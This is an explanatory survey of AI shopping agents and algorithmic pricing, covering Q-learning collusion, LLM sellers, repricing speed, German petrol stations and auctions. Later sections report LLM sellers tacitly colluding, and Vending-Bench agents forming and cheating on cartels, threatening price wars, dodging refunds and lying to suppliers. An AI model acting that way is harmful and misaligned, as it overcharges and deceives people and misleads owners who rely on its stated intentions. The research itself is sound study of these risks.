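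The effect varied widely around those averages. In three quarters of the cases, the new text made no significant difference, but in the rest it could matter a lot. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and one phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini. The products hadn't improved, and because the shares add up to 100%, other sellers lost what these gained. In each test, only one of the eight sellers rewrote its text. If all of them did, much of the advantage might cancel out, and sellers would have to keep rewriting to avoid falling behind.

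The shop can steer agents more strongly than sellers can because it controls positions and badges. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market where a good position adds as much as 1.30 to a product's appeal to agents, while the usual differences in quality and price amount to about 0.15. These assumed values make placement almost entirely determine which product an agent chooses. The models in *PriceBench* that responded strongly to price would be much harder to steer.

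### Many buyers, one model

A quirk shared by a million agents can determine which firms survive, not just what one person buys. In the mock shop, some staplers never sold. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its watch purchases, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Fitbit would get 45% of watch sales if every buyer used Claude, but about 32% if buyers were split evenly among the three models.

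These shares measure what agents chose only when the prompt asked for a product that would suit "a typical person". Real users give their agents different requests, which should spread demand more widely. But Kireyev found that more capable models choose more consistently, so better agents could concentrate sales further if buyers say little about what they want. This is an inference, since no study has tracked a real market as its customers moved to a shared model.

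Established sellers seem likely to gain most. In the mock shop, having twice as many reviews made up for a price 17% to 37% higher, and a new seller can't match an established seller's number of reviews. In the hotel tests, 11 of the 23 responsive models preferred all five big chains to a similar independent hotel. That number fell to 7 after Kireyev accounted for neighborhood. Models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different companies.

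Buyers who use different models might still end up with the same product. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) records which products leading models recommend, not what buyers purchase. (AEO is answer engine optimization, the business of getting AI systems to recommend a product.) In 28 of 161 categories, all the models had the same top recommendation. For package managers, a kind of programming tool, their top recommendation was pnpm. The better-known npm appeared in all 42 answers but never came first. Latent Space also reports that the models tended to recommend their own makers' coding tools, although some of OpenAI's models recommended Claude.

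Buyers whose preferences differ from the model's have the most to lose. In *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same options. The more expensive rooms were often better, so neither average is wrong in itself. But GPT-5.4 chose as if one extra point on a ten-point review score were worth $107 a night, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, as if it were worth $500. Suppose one room costs $150 and has a score of 8.0, while another costs $250 and has a score of 8.5. Nano would tend to book the $250 room, which would leave a traveller who values the extra half point at only $10 worse off by $90. A traveller who cares a great deal about comfort could lose by using GPT-5.4, because it gives less weight to review scores.

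Nobody has measured such losses directly, because Kireyev didn't ask people to choose among the same rooms. Published estimates of what people pay for an extra review point range from nothing to about $61, which is less than the figure for every model he could estimate reliably. The studies measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that an agent without instructions may overspend on quality for many ordinary travellers too.

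People can protect themselves by telling their agents what they want. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, color or brand. The risk is greater for tastes that people don't think to mention, and short interviews like those in Project Swap can miss these.

Agents can also overlook a seller that suits unusual buyers. In the model by Lucier and colleagues, each buyer's search leaves a record that guides later buyers. Easier search makes buyers better off in the long run. But if the platform records that a caterer failed an agent's checks without recording which one, more thorough checks can make later buyers worse off. A caterer that was busy on one date looks the same as one that can't handle an allergy, and agents may stop asking it before buyers learn how useful it is.

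## Pricing algorithms that learn from rivals

A shopping agent can choose only among the prices that sellers post. At many online shops and petrol stations, software sets those prices and changes them when rivals change theirs. Because buyers don't haggle, their share of the surplus depends mostly on how hard the sellers compete.

In the earlier example, two firms each have a unit cost of 40, and each sells 100 − 5 × its own price + 4 × its rival's price. If each maximizes its own profit, both charge 50 and earn 500 each. In a cartel, both would charge 70 and earn 900 each. But a firm that secretly cut its price to 58 would earn 1,620 until the other reacted, so a cartel usually needs an agreement or a threat to hold it together. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements. Economists worry that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without such an agreement.

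### How Q-learning sets a price

Most simulations of this problem use Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The program starts with no knowledge of demand or its rival. It keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, it can face and a column for each price it can charge. If the state is the pair of prices that two firms charged last period, and each firm can choose from 15 prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the profit from charging that price now and choosing well afterwards, with later profit counting for less.

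In every period, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the row for the current state.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest Q in that row. Sometimes it explores, which means that it picks a price at random.
3. It records its profit and the new state.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new state)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on new experience, and δ is a discount factor like the one in Rubinstein's model. Suppose both firms charged 62 last period, and one program's Q for charging 62 again is 16,000. The program charges 62 and earns 836, and the highest Q in the new state is 16,500. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the updated Q is 0.85 × 16,000 + 0.15 × (836 + 0.95 × 16,500), or about 16,077.

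The algorithm can learn to collude because its update includes a term for the new state. A price cut may bring in a large profit today, but if it leads to a state in which the rival also charges little, the low estimates for that state reduce the cut's estimated value.

Researchers measure the result with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

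The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 if the firms earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. If two firms charge 62, their profit is 836, compared with 500 under competition and 900 under monopoly, so the index is (836 − 500)/(900 − 500) = 0.84, or 84%. Their price has risen only 60% of the way from the competitive price of 50 to the monopoly price of 70, but the index is higher because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

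### Two sellers that learn to collude

The founding result comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs set prices for similar products. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. A session normally ended when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all these settings.

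To find out what kept prices high, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. They used a setting where the average profit gain was 85%, a unit cost 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program responded to the cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The response works like a punishment in a human cartel, except that it ends quickly.

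More sellers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### When one firm has lower costs

Unequal firms usually find it harder to collude because they have to settle on both a price level and how to divide the profit. Calvano and colleagues tested this by keeping one firm's unit cost at 1 and lowering the other's. The last column shows the ratio of the high-cost firm's profit to the low-cost firm's, after dividing each profit by what that firm would earn under competition.

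| Low-cost firm's unit cost | Its market share under competition | Profit gain | High-cost firm's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 85% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 59% | 81% | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 76% | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 71% | 1.44 |

The high-cost firm gained more in proportion to its competitive profit, and this difference grew with the cost gap. By a rough calculation from the researchers' demand formula, when the unit costs were 1 and 0.50, the high-cost firm's profit rose by about 78% and the low-cost firm's by about 41%. But the low-cost firm started with nearly four times the profit, so it gained about twice as much money. Results were almost identical when one firm had a more popular product instead of a lower cost, with the firm selling the less popular product gaining more in proportion.

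To maximize their joint profit, the firms would have to shift sales to the one with lower costs. The other might then earn less than under competition, and the low-cost firm has no way to compensate it. The programs instead settled on prices that left the high-cost firm better off but gave up some joint profit. This explains at least part of the fall in the profit gain from 85% to 71%.

Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, gave Q-learning programs a different task: choosing how much each firm produces when the market price is 91 minus total output. They used seven pairs of unit costs, from 19 and 19 to 1 and 37, chosen so that total output under competition would always be 48. The programs produced only about 40 in total. Both firms' profits rose by roughly the same percentage, so the firm with lower costs gained more money. With costs of 13 and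 25, for example, competitive profits are 900 and 324, so a 5% rise would be worth 45 to the first firm and 16 to the second.

Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal industries may be relatively more collusive when algorithms make the decisions, though this depends on the measure. They compare total output with what a monopolist would produce, and the most unequal pair of firms restricted output even more than that. But this pair's joint profit was about 1,800, the same as under competition, while the equal pair earned about 1,275, close to the monopoly level of 1,296. On the profit-gain index, collusion fell from about 85% for the equal pair to roughly zero for the most unequal pair. Buyers in the most unequal market still paid more than under competition, but the firms' total profit didn't rise because the high-cost firm kept producing.

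### How much of this is real collusion?

One objection is that the programs take too long to learn. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the programs needed more than 1.5 million periods on average, which is over 14 years if prices change every five minutes. The researchers reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm can train its program in simulations before using it.

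Training in advance helps less in pricing than in a board game, because a pricing program partly learns how to cooperate with one particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which prices became competitive when programs faced opponents they had not trained against. Prices might therefore fall when a firm replaces its pricing software, though perhaps only briefly.

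The results also depend on choices that a programmer might make without much thought. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit gain ranged from 72% to 98% depending on the starting estimates and how the programs explored. It fell to 61% when the list of possible prices extended to just below cost. It fell to 57% when the programs remembered two periods instead of one, partly because the longer memory required a much larger table, which the programs hadn't explored as thoroughly. When a rival entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and price cuts were profitable more than half the time.

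Researchers disagree about how exploration affects whether pricing programs learn to collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that could reach more competitive prices, for instance when exploration favored low prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that those programs explored mechanically, and maintain that programs that explore at random do learn to collude.

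High prices can also result from poor learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices once experimentation ends, because they never learned what undercutting would earn. Economists call collusion spurious when the programs have failed to find a profitable price cut, and genuine when the threat of punishment keeps prices up.

*Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hansen, Misra and Pai, studies pricing programs that have no data on the rival's price and can therefore misjudge demand. In the example with a unit cost of 40, a firm that lowers its price by 1 on its own sells 5 more units. If both firms happen to lower their prices by 1 together, each sells only 1 more. A program that tracks only its own sales could then estimate that its price has little effect on demand. Based on that estimate, it would charge 70, the cartel price, without any punishment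 or threat of punishment.

Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that high prices in their own market don't come mainly from poor learning. Programs without memory can't punish a price cut, and their profit gain was under 20%, much of it an effect of the limited list of prices. Programs that had memory but gave little weight to future profit also earned only modest gains. In the setting they examined closely, both programs were making their best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average the programs earned only 0.2% less than they could have. Other designs can still produce spurious collusion, in which poor learning keeps prices high. Buyers pay too much either way, but the cause affects how long high prices last, since a seller with a better program would profit by ending spurious collusion.

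### Different settings, different data

In most of these experiments, both firms use the same software with the same settings. Calvano and colleagues also tested pairs in which one program had a different learning rate or amount of exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to between 77% and 82%. The program that updated its estimates more slowly earned more than its rival, and the one that explored more earned less. A firm could choose these settings strategically, much as the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model choose a manager's pay. Both firms have a reason to choose slow updating if it raises a firm's profit.

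Buyers can benefit when rival firms' pricing algorithms learn from different data. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay and set prices accordingly. The firms may compete less when their algorithms are similar. If each algorithm overestimates what a customer will pay in 20% of cases and both make the same mistakes, 20% of customers get two offers that are too high. If the mistakes are unrelated, only 4% do, and everyone else gets at least one offer that isn't too high. The paper raises the possibility that a firm would accept less accurate predictions to make them more like its rival's. Competition authorities might see that as evidence against the firm, because it would have no reason to choose a worse algorithm except to reduce competition.

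### The seller that reprices fastest

Sellers can also differ in how often they change their prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. Brown and MacKay don't reveal which retailer followed which pattern.

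The two fastest retailers responded to price changes by the slow ones. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and the second fastest did so 34% more often. The fastest retailer also had the lowest prices. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

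Brown and MacKay explain how competition from fast sellers can raise everyone's prices. If a slow seller cuts its price, the fast seller soon cuts its price too, so the slow seller wins few extra customers. The slow seller therefore does better by charging a high price, which the fast seller can undercut while still charging more than it would if all sellers were equally fast. In their example, two identical firms have no production costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 − its own price + its rival's price.

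| When the second firm can reprice | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the first firm does | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Once more, halfway through | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Almost instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Both firms gain, and the fast one gains more. The slow firm has no reason to catch up, because if both reprice equally often, prices return to 1. In the middle case, the slow firm would even give up some profit to stay slow. This uneven split could therefore last, unlike an advantage that rivals can remove by buying the same software.

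Equally fast firms can still end up charging high prices if both can commit to a formula that reacts to the other's price. Suppose each firm charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.50, the cartel price in this market, and neither can gain by changing its price while the other keeps its formula. The formulas would look like ordinary price tracking to an outsider.

The 2021 version of Brown and MacKay's paper estimates the size of the effect by fitting a model of demand to the five retailers and comparing it with a simulation in which all five set prices at the same time. Differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2% and total profits by 9.6%, and lowered consumers' gains by 4.1%. Profit rose by 22% for the fastest retailer and by about 4% for the two retailers that set prices weekly. These figures depend on the model, which assumes that all five retailers have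 the same costs and uses Google searches as a stand-in for sales. The price gaps are real, but differences in customers' loyalty could cause part of them. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs weren't the main reason for the gaps.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) considers a fast seller that can commit to its pricing rule for many periods. Suppose its program undercuts heavily whenever the slow seller charges less than 80, and eases off at 80 or above. The slow seller may then do best by charging 80, even if it cares only about today's profit and could never sustain a cartel. In the model, the fast seller can earn more than it would from full collusion, and consumers can end up worse off than under a cartel. When the slow seller used a learning program, simulated prices quickly moved to this outcome. In WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic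 coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (2026), MacKay explained that the fast seller needs a powerful program and has to be fairly large. The research didn't examine which companies, if any, do this.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let researchers study what happens when real competitors adopt it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behavior changed abruptly. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

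Directly comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software when it already expects higher margins. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. A decision at headquarters makes a station more likely to get the software, but should have little to do with the station's local conditions.

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report in a 2023 summary that adopting the software raised margins, and by more in competitive markets. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated a 9% increase for stations with a local competitor and found no increase for stations without one. The published estimates may differ. Weaker competition explains this pattern better than improved understanding of customers, which should have raised margins at isolated stations too.

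The working paper also examined local markets with just two stations. Average margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The margin is only the part of the price that a station keeps, so the pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, for example, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents. The reported margins are averages for the two stations together, so they don't show whether one gained more than the other.

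The lack of effect from a single adopter seems to conflict with Brown and MacKay's model, in which one faster seller is enough to raise prices. They suggest that the German stations may instead have colluded or committed to rules for reacting to each other's prices. The size of the speed gap may also matter. A retailer that reprices every hour has a large advantage over one that reprices on Sundays, but a petrol station without the software may still change its prices several times a day, so a single adopter might not be fast enough to discourage its rival from cutting prices.

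## Language models as competing sellers

A Q-learning program has to discover by trial and error that high prices can last, while a language model can set a plausible price from the start because its training text includes many discussions of price wars, cartels and discounts. The model's owner gives it an objective in ordinary language, and if it has an email account, it can write to its rivals.

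These differences weaken the objection that pricing algorithms take too long to learn to collude. They also create a new uncertainty for owners, who can't easily predict how a model will interpret their instructions. These issues already matter in practice because several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

### Two sellers and two prompts

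In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two LLM sellers into Calvano and colleagues' market, where a unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each of 300 periods, each agent receives both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with the notes it wrote in the previous period. It then writes new notes and sets a price. Neither agent is told the demand formula or that its rival is a machine, and the two can't exchange messages.

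The main experiment used GPT-4 with two prompts that made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The sales prompt encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

Both prompts led to prices well above the competitive level. Sellers with the sales prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and their profit-gain index comes to 55%. Sellers with the profit prompt charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. When asked, these sellers also said that lower prices increase sales, so the sales prompt seems to have changed the model's focus rather than given it new information.

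Wording had a similar effect when the agents were buyers. In an auction with two bidders, Fish and colleagues told some pairs that lower bids mean lower payments and other pairs that higher bids win more often. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value in the first case and 0.6% in the second.

A February 2026 repeat of the pricing experiment, using GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, produced an average price of 1.79 and a profit-gain index of about 43%. The newer model therefore still overcharged buyers, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

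### Why prices stay high

GPT-4's notes suggest that its decisions were aimed at avoiding price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about preventing one, and the profit prompt produced more of these than the sales prompt. But a model's written reasons may not be the cause of its decisions.

To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original, or about 4% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both tests erased the old notes, so the erasure can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other. Worry about price wars therefore does raise prices, but each trial measured only one decision,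 so the effect over a whole run could be larger or smaller.

The evidence that these agents would punish a price cut is weaker. With the profit prompt, a rival's price that was 0.10 lower was associated with an agent's price only about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the sales prompt, the difference was about 0.002. GPT-4 seems to have been more inclined to avoid price wars than to start one. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, by contrast, answered a forced price cut with a large cut of their own. However, Fish and colleagues measured responses to ordinary price movements, so a large, sudden cut might have provoked a stronger response.

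In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues stated in the sales prompt that profit now is better than profit later, but the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their notes. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to reason about it more.

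### When the sellers differ

Two competing shops will rarely use the same model with the same prompt. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

The earlier example, in which two competing firms earn 500 each, shows how this can happen. If one charges 64 and the other 62, the first earns 672 and the second 1,012. Both gain from the high prices, but most of the extra profit goes to the firm with the slightly lower price. As in Fershtman and Judd's model of managers' pay, the instructions an owner gives also affect the rival. The seller with the profit prompt charged less against a seller with the sales prompt than against a copy of itself.

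In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one difference at a time between sellers built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximize profit over a long or short period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
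| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has more reason to cut its price because it ignores the price war that may follow. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices has trouble noticing a cut, so it can't credibly threaten to punish one. Models of different sizes kept prices high because the larger one led and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle.

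Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion, but the mixed pair's 10% is almost exactly midway between the results for the two uniform pairs. A single short-sighted seller lowers prices, and there is no sign that the mismatch itself lowers them further.

Their short-sighted agents priced competitively, while Fish and colleagues' prompt to discount future profit had no effect, perhaps because it was a weaker instruction. An agent told to prefer earlier profit can still plan for hundreds of periods, while an agent with a very short horizon has no reason to.

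Using models from different providers doesn't reliably protect buyers from collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on experiments in which LLM firms divided markets without exchanging messages, each specializing in some of the products. In its own tests, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of identical models, according to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

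### Four models in one market

Lee provides the most detailed evidence on which seller profits. The experiment used one cheap model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Four sellers competed for 200 periods without communicating, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

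The table shows the profit-gain index for the two sellers that used the model on the left when the other two used the model at the top. Where the model names match, all four sellers used that model.

| Model | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude | 95% | 79% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 87% | 39% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT | 17% | −32% | −48% | −15% |

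The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because they priced too high, not because they competed hard. Their average price was 2.62, and at that level many customers bought nothing. Gemini sellers also overpriced in four of their 20 uniform runs, where every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

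The average collusion index was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across uniform markets, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive, with an index of 2%. For the two-model markets, the evidence that mixing had an effect is weak once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

Opening prices help explain the pattern. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Sellers cut their prices during the first 30 periods, and then Gemini and Claude mostly stopped responding to rivals. Prices tended to settle higher in markets with two Gemini sellers. When Claude faced DeepSeek, which undercut more often early on, prices fell further before Claude's price settled.

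Including a GPT seller mainly made prices less stable. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of 120 runs without one.

In markets with two models, the one that charged less usually earned more of the profit. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek's sellers earned about 22% more by the index. Gemini let this continue: once the market had settled, it cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than every model it was paired with, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

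A bigger price cut would have a much larger effect. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, its profit per period rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while the profit of each other seller falls from 0.20 to 0.08, roughly the competitive level.

Lee concludes that the model that raises the price gains the least. That is true of Gemini compared with Claude or DeepSeek in the same market, but a firm choosing a model also needs to know what it would earn with a different one. Against two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's index was 59%, compared with 27% for Claude and 24% for DeepSeek. Gemini was also the best choice against Claude and against GPT. A firm could therefore earn less than a rival and still have chosen the most profitable model.

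This comparison is limited because two sellers always changed models together and some of the gaps are still uncertain after 20 runs. Lee also expects the ranking of models to change as providers update them.

### Vending machines on one street

Sellers that can write to one another don't have to signal through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, created by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. According to TechFeed, the agents could email, trade with and pay one another, and they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models.

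In the July 2026 games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 each. The others agreed, but Sol immediately charged $2.14, as TechCrunch reported in a passage quoted by Reece (2026). When Claude Opus 5 matched the cut the next day, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus, according to Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*. Opus also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to its minimum retail prices, and threatened a price war if they refused.

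Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across six games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts don't show which model broke the largest share of its agreements, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six games.

By contrast, three newer models did not collude in any of the four September games that Andon Labs describes in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The table gives average final balances, with TechFeed's figures for July.

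| Games | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, about $7,400 | Claude Opus 5, about $7,000 | Kimi K3, about $3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, about $10,500 | Claude Opus 5.5, about $8,100 | Grok 4.7, about $7,900 |

Some press reports named Opus 5 the July winner. Vending Times, for example, reported a balance of $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as the model's average when it ran a machine without competitors.

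Total balances were about 50% higher in September than in July, and the gap between first and last place was smaller. Sellers evidently didn't need a cartel to earn well. Better models probably account for much of the increase, so this comparison can't show whether the July cartels helped or hurt the sellers.

All three September models also deceived suppliers. In a game without competitors, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. An agent that refuses to collude with competitors may still take surplus from its suppliers by lying.

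Avoiding cartels may sometimes cost a seller money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models and performed worse. But it also stopped using other deceptive tactics, so its lower earnings can't be attributed to avoiding cartels alone. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without colluding.

### From simulated sellers to real ones

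The July games show that a model can propose a cartel, join one and cheat on it without a person suggesting any of this. Six games with three models are too small a sample to establish how often deployed sellers would do the same, however many messages each game contains, and each model's behavior depends partly on the others'.

Models are also scored only on their final bank balance, so one that follows its objective closely has little reason to protect customers or its reputation. In a real shop, angry customers might stop buying, and the owner might face a lawsuit. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across the six games and reasoned in one of them that ignoring refund requests had no clear penalty. But GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so the objective alone doesn't explain Opus's behavior.

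Opus 5 also proposed price floors after recognizing that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. An owner who asks a model whether it would collude may therefore learn little from the answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, it said it wouldn't, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment.

It is also unclear how well an explicit ban on collusion works. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI*, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that agents did respond to instructions not to collude. A firm would have to test its own model and wording, and repeat the test after each update. Andon Labs' results for Claude went from cartels in every game to none within two months, though Claude's rivals had also changed.

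Simulated customers are also easier to win than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs devise and run real businesses. In December 2026, its page showed that Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503. Sellers with so few customers have little opportunity to overcharge, so collusion is a more immediate concern for established firms that let an agent set their prices.

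### Even profits and high prices

Sellers can share profits almost equally while buyers do badly. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, the two models' profits were within about 5% of each other, and buyers got 32% of the surplus, about the same as under a monopoly. In the market with one seller of each model, the most profitable seller earned more than twice as much as the least profitable one, but buyers got 74% of the surplus.

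The markets also differed in efficiency, because some buyers drop out when prices are high. Based on a calculation from Lee's figures, sellers and buyers together realized about 83% of the possible surplus in the Gemini and Claude market and 97% in the market with all four models. With four GPT sellers, they realized only about 40%, which left both sides worse off than under competition.

Unequal profits don't guarantee buyers a good price, however. When Sol broke the $2.15 agreement, Opus sold nothing that day, according to Pogled.info, but Sol's customers saved only one cent a bottle.

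## Auctions, matching rules and mediators

When agents haggle or post prices, the result depends heavily on which agents are involved. An auction leaves them fewer decisions. Each agent names a price, and a fixed rule determines who trades and what they pay, so agents don't have to persuade each other. This should help people with weak agents, as long as those agents can follow the rule.

### Three buyers and three sellers

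Suppose three people value a bicycle at 100, 80 and 65, and three owners of identical bicycles have costs of 50, 60 and 75. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks. The simplest version is a call market, in which everyone submits one sealed price. If they all submit their true limits, a program can clear the market in three steps:

1. It ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest.
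2. It pairs them in that order for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask.
3. It sets one price for everybody, halfway between the bid and the ask of the last pair that trades.

| Bid | Ask | Trade? | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | Yes, at 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 60 | Yes, at 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 65 | 75 | No | 0 | 0 |

The total surplus is 70, the most these six people can achieve. If they had met at random and haggled, the buyer at 65 might have bought from the owner at 50, the buyer at 80 from the owner at 60, and the buyer at 100 from the owner at 75. That would have made three sales instead of two, but the total surplus would have been only 60.

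Traders can still sometimes gain by misstating their values. If the buyer who values the item at 80 bids 70, the price falls to 65 and the buyer gains 15 instead of 10. But if this buyer bids 68 and the owner who values it at 60 asks 72, they don't trade and lose a combined gain of 20.

Most large stock exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which traders can make offers at any time. Everyone sees the highest standing bid and the lowest standing ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trade happens when someone accepts the best price on the other side, so each trade can have a different price.

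### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that picked prices at random but couldn't buy above their valuation or sell below their cost. This restriction alone was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%.

The bicycle example shows why so little skill can be enough. Suppose people trade at random, but never at a loss, until no possible deal remains. The buyers at 100 and 80 can afford any of the three bicycles, so both will end up with one. Either they buy the two cheapest, for a total gain of 70, or all three bicycles sell, for a total gain of 60. Efficiency is therefore at least 60/70, or about 86%.

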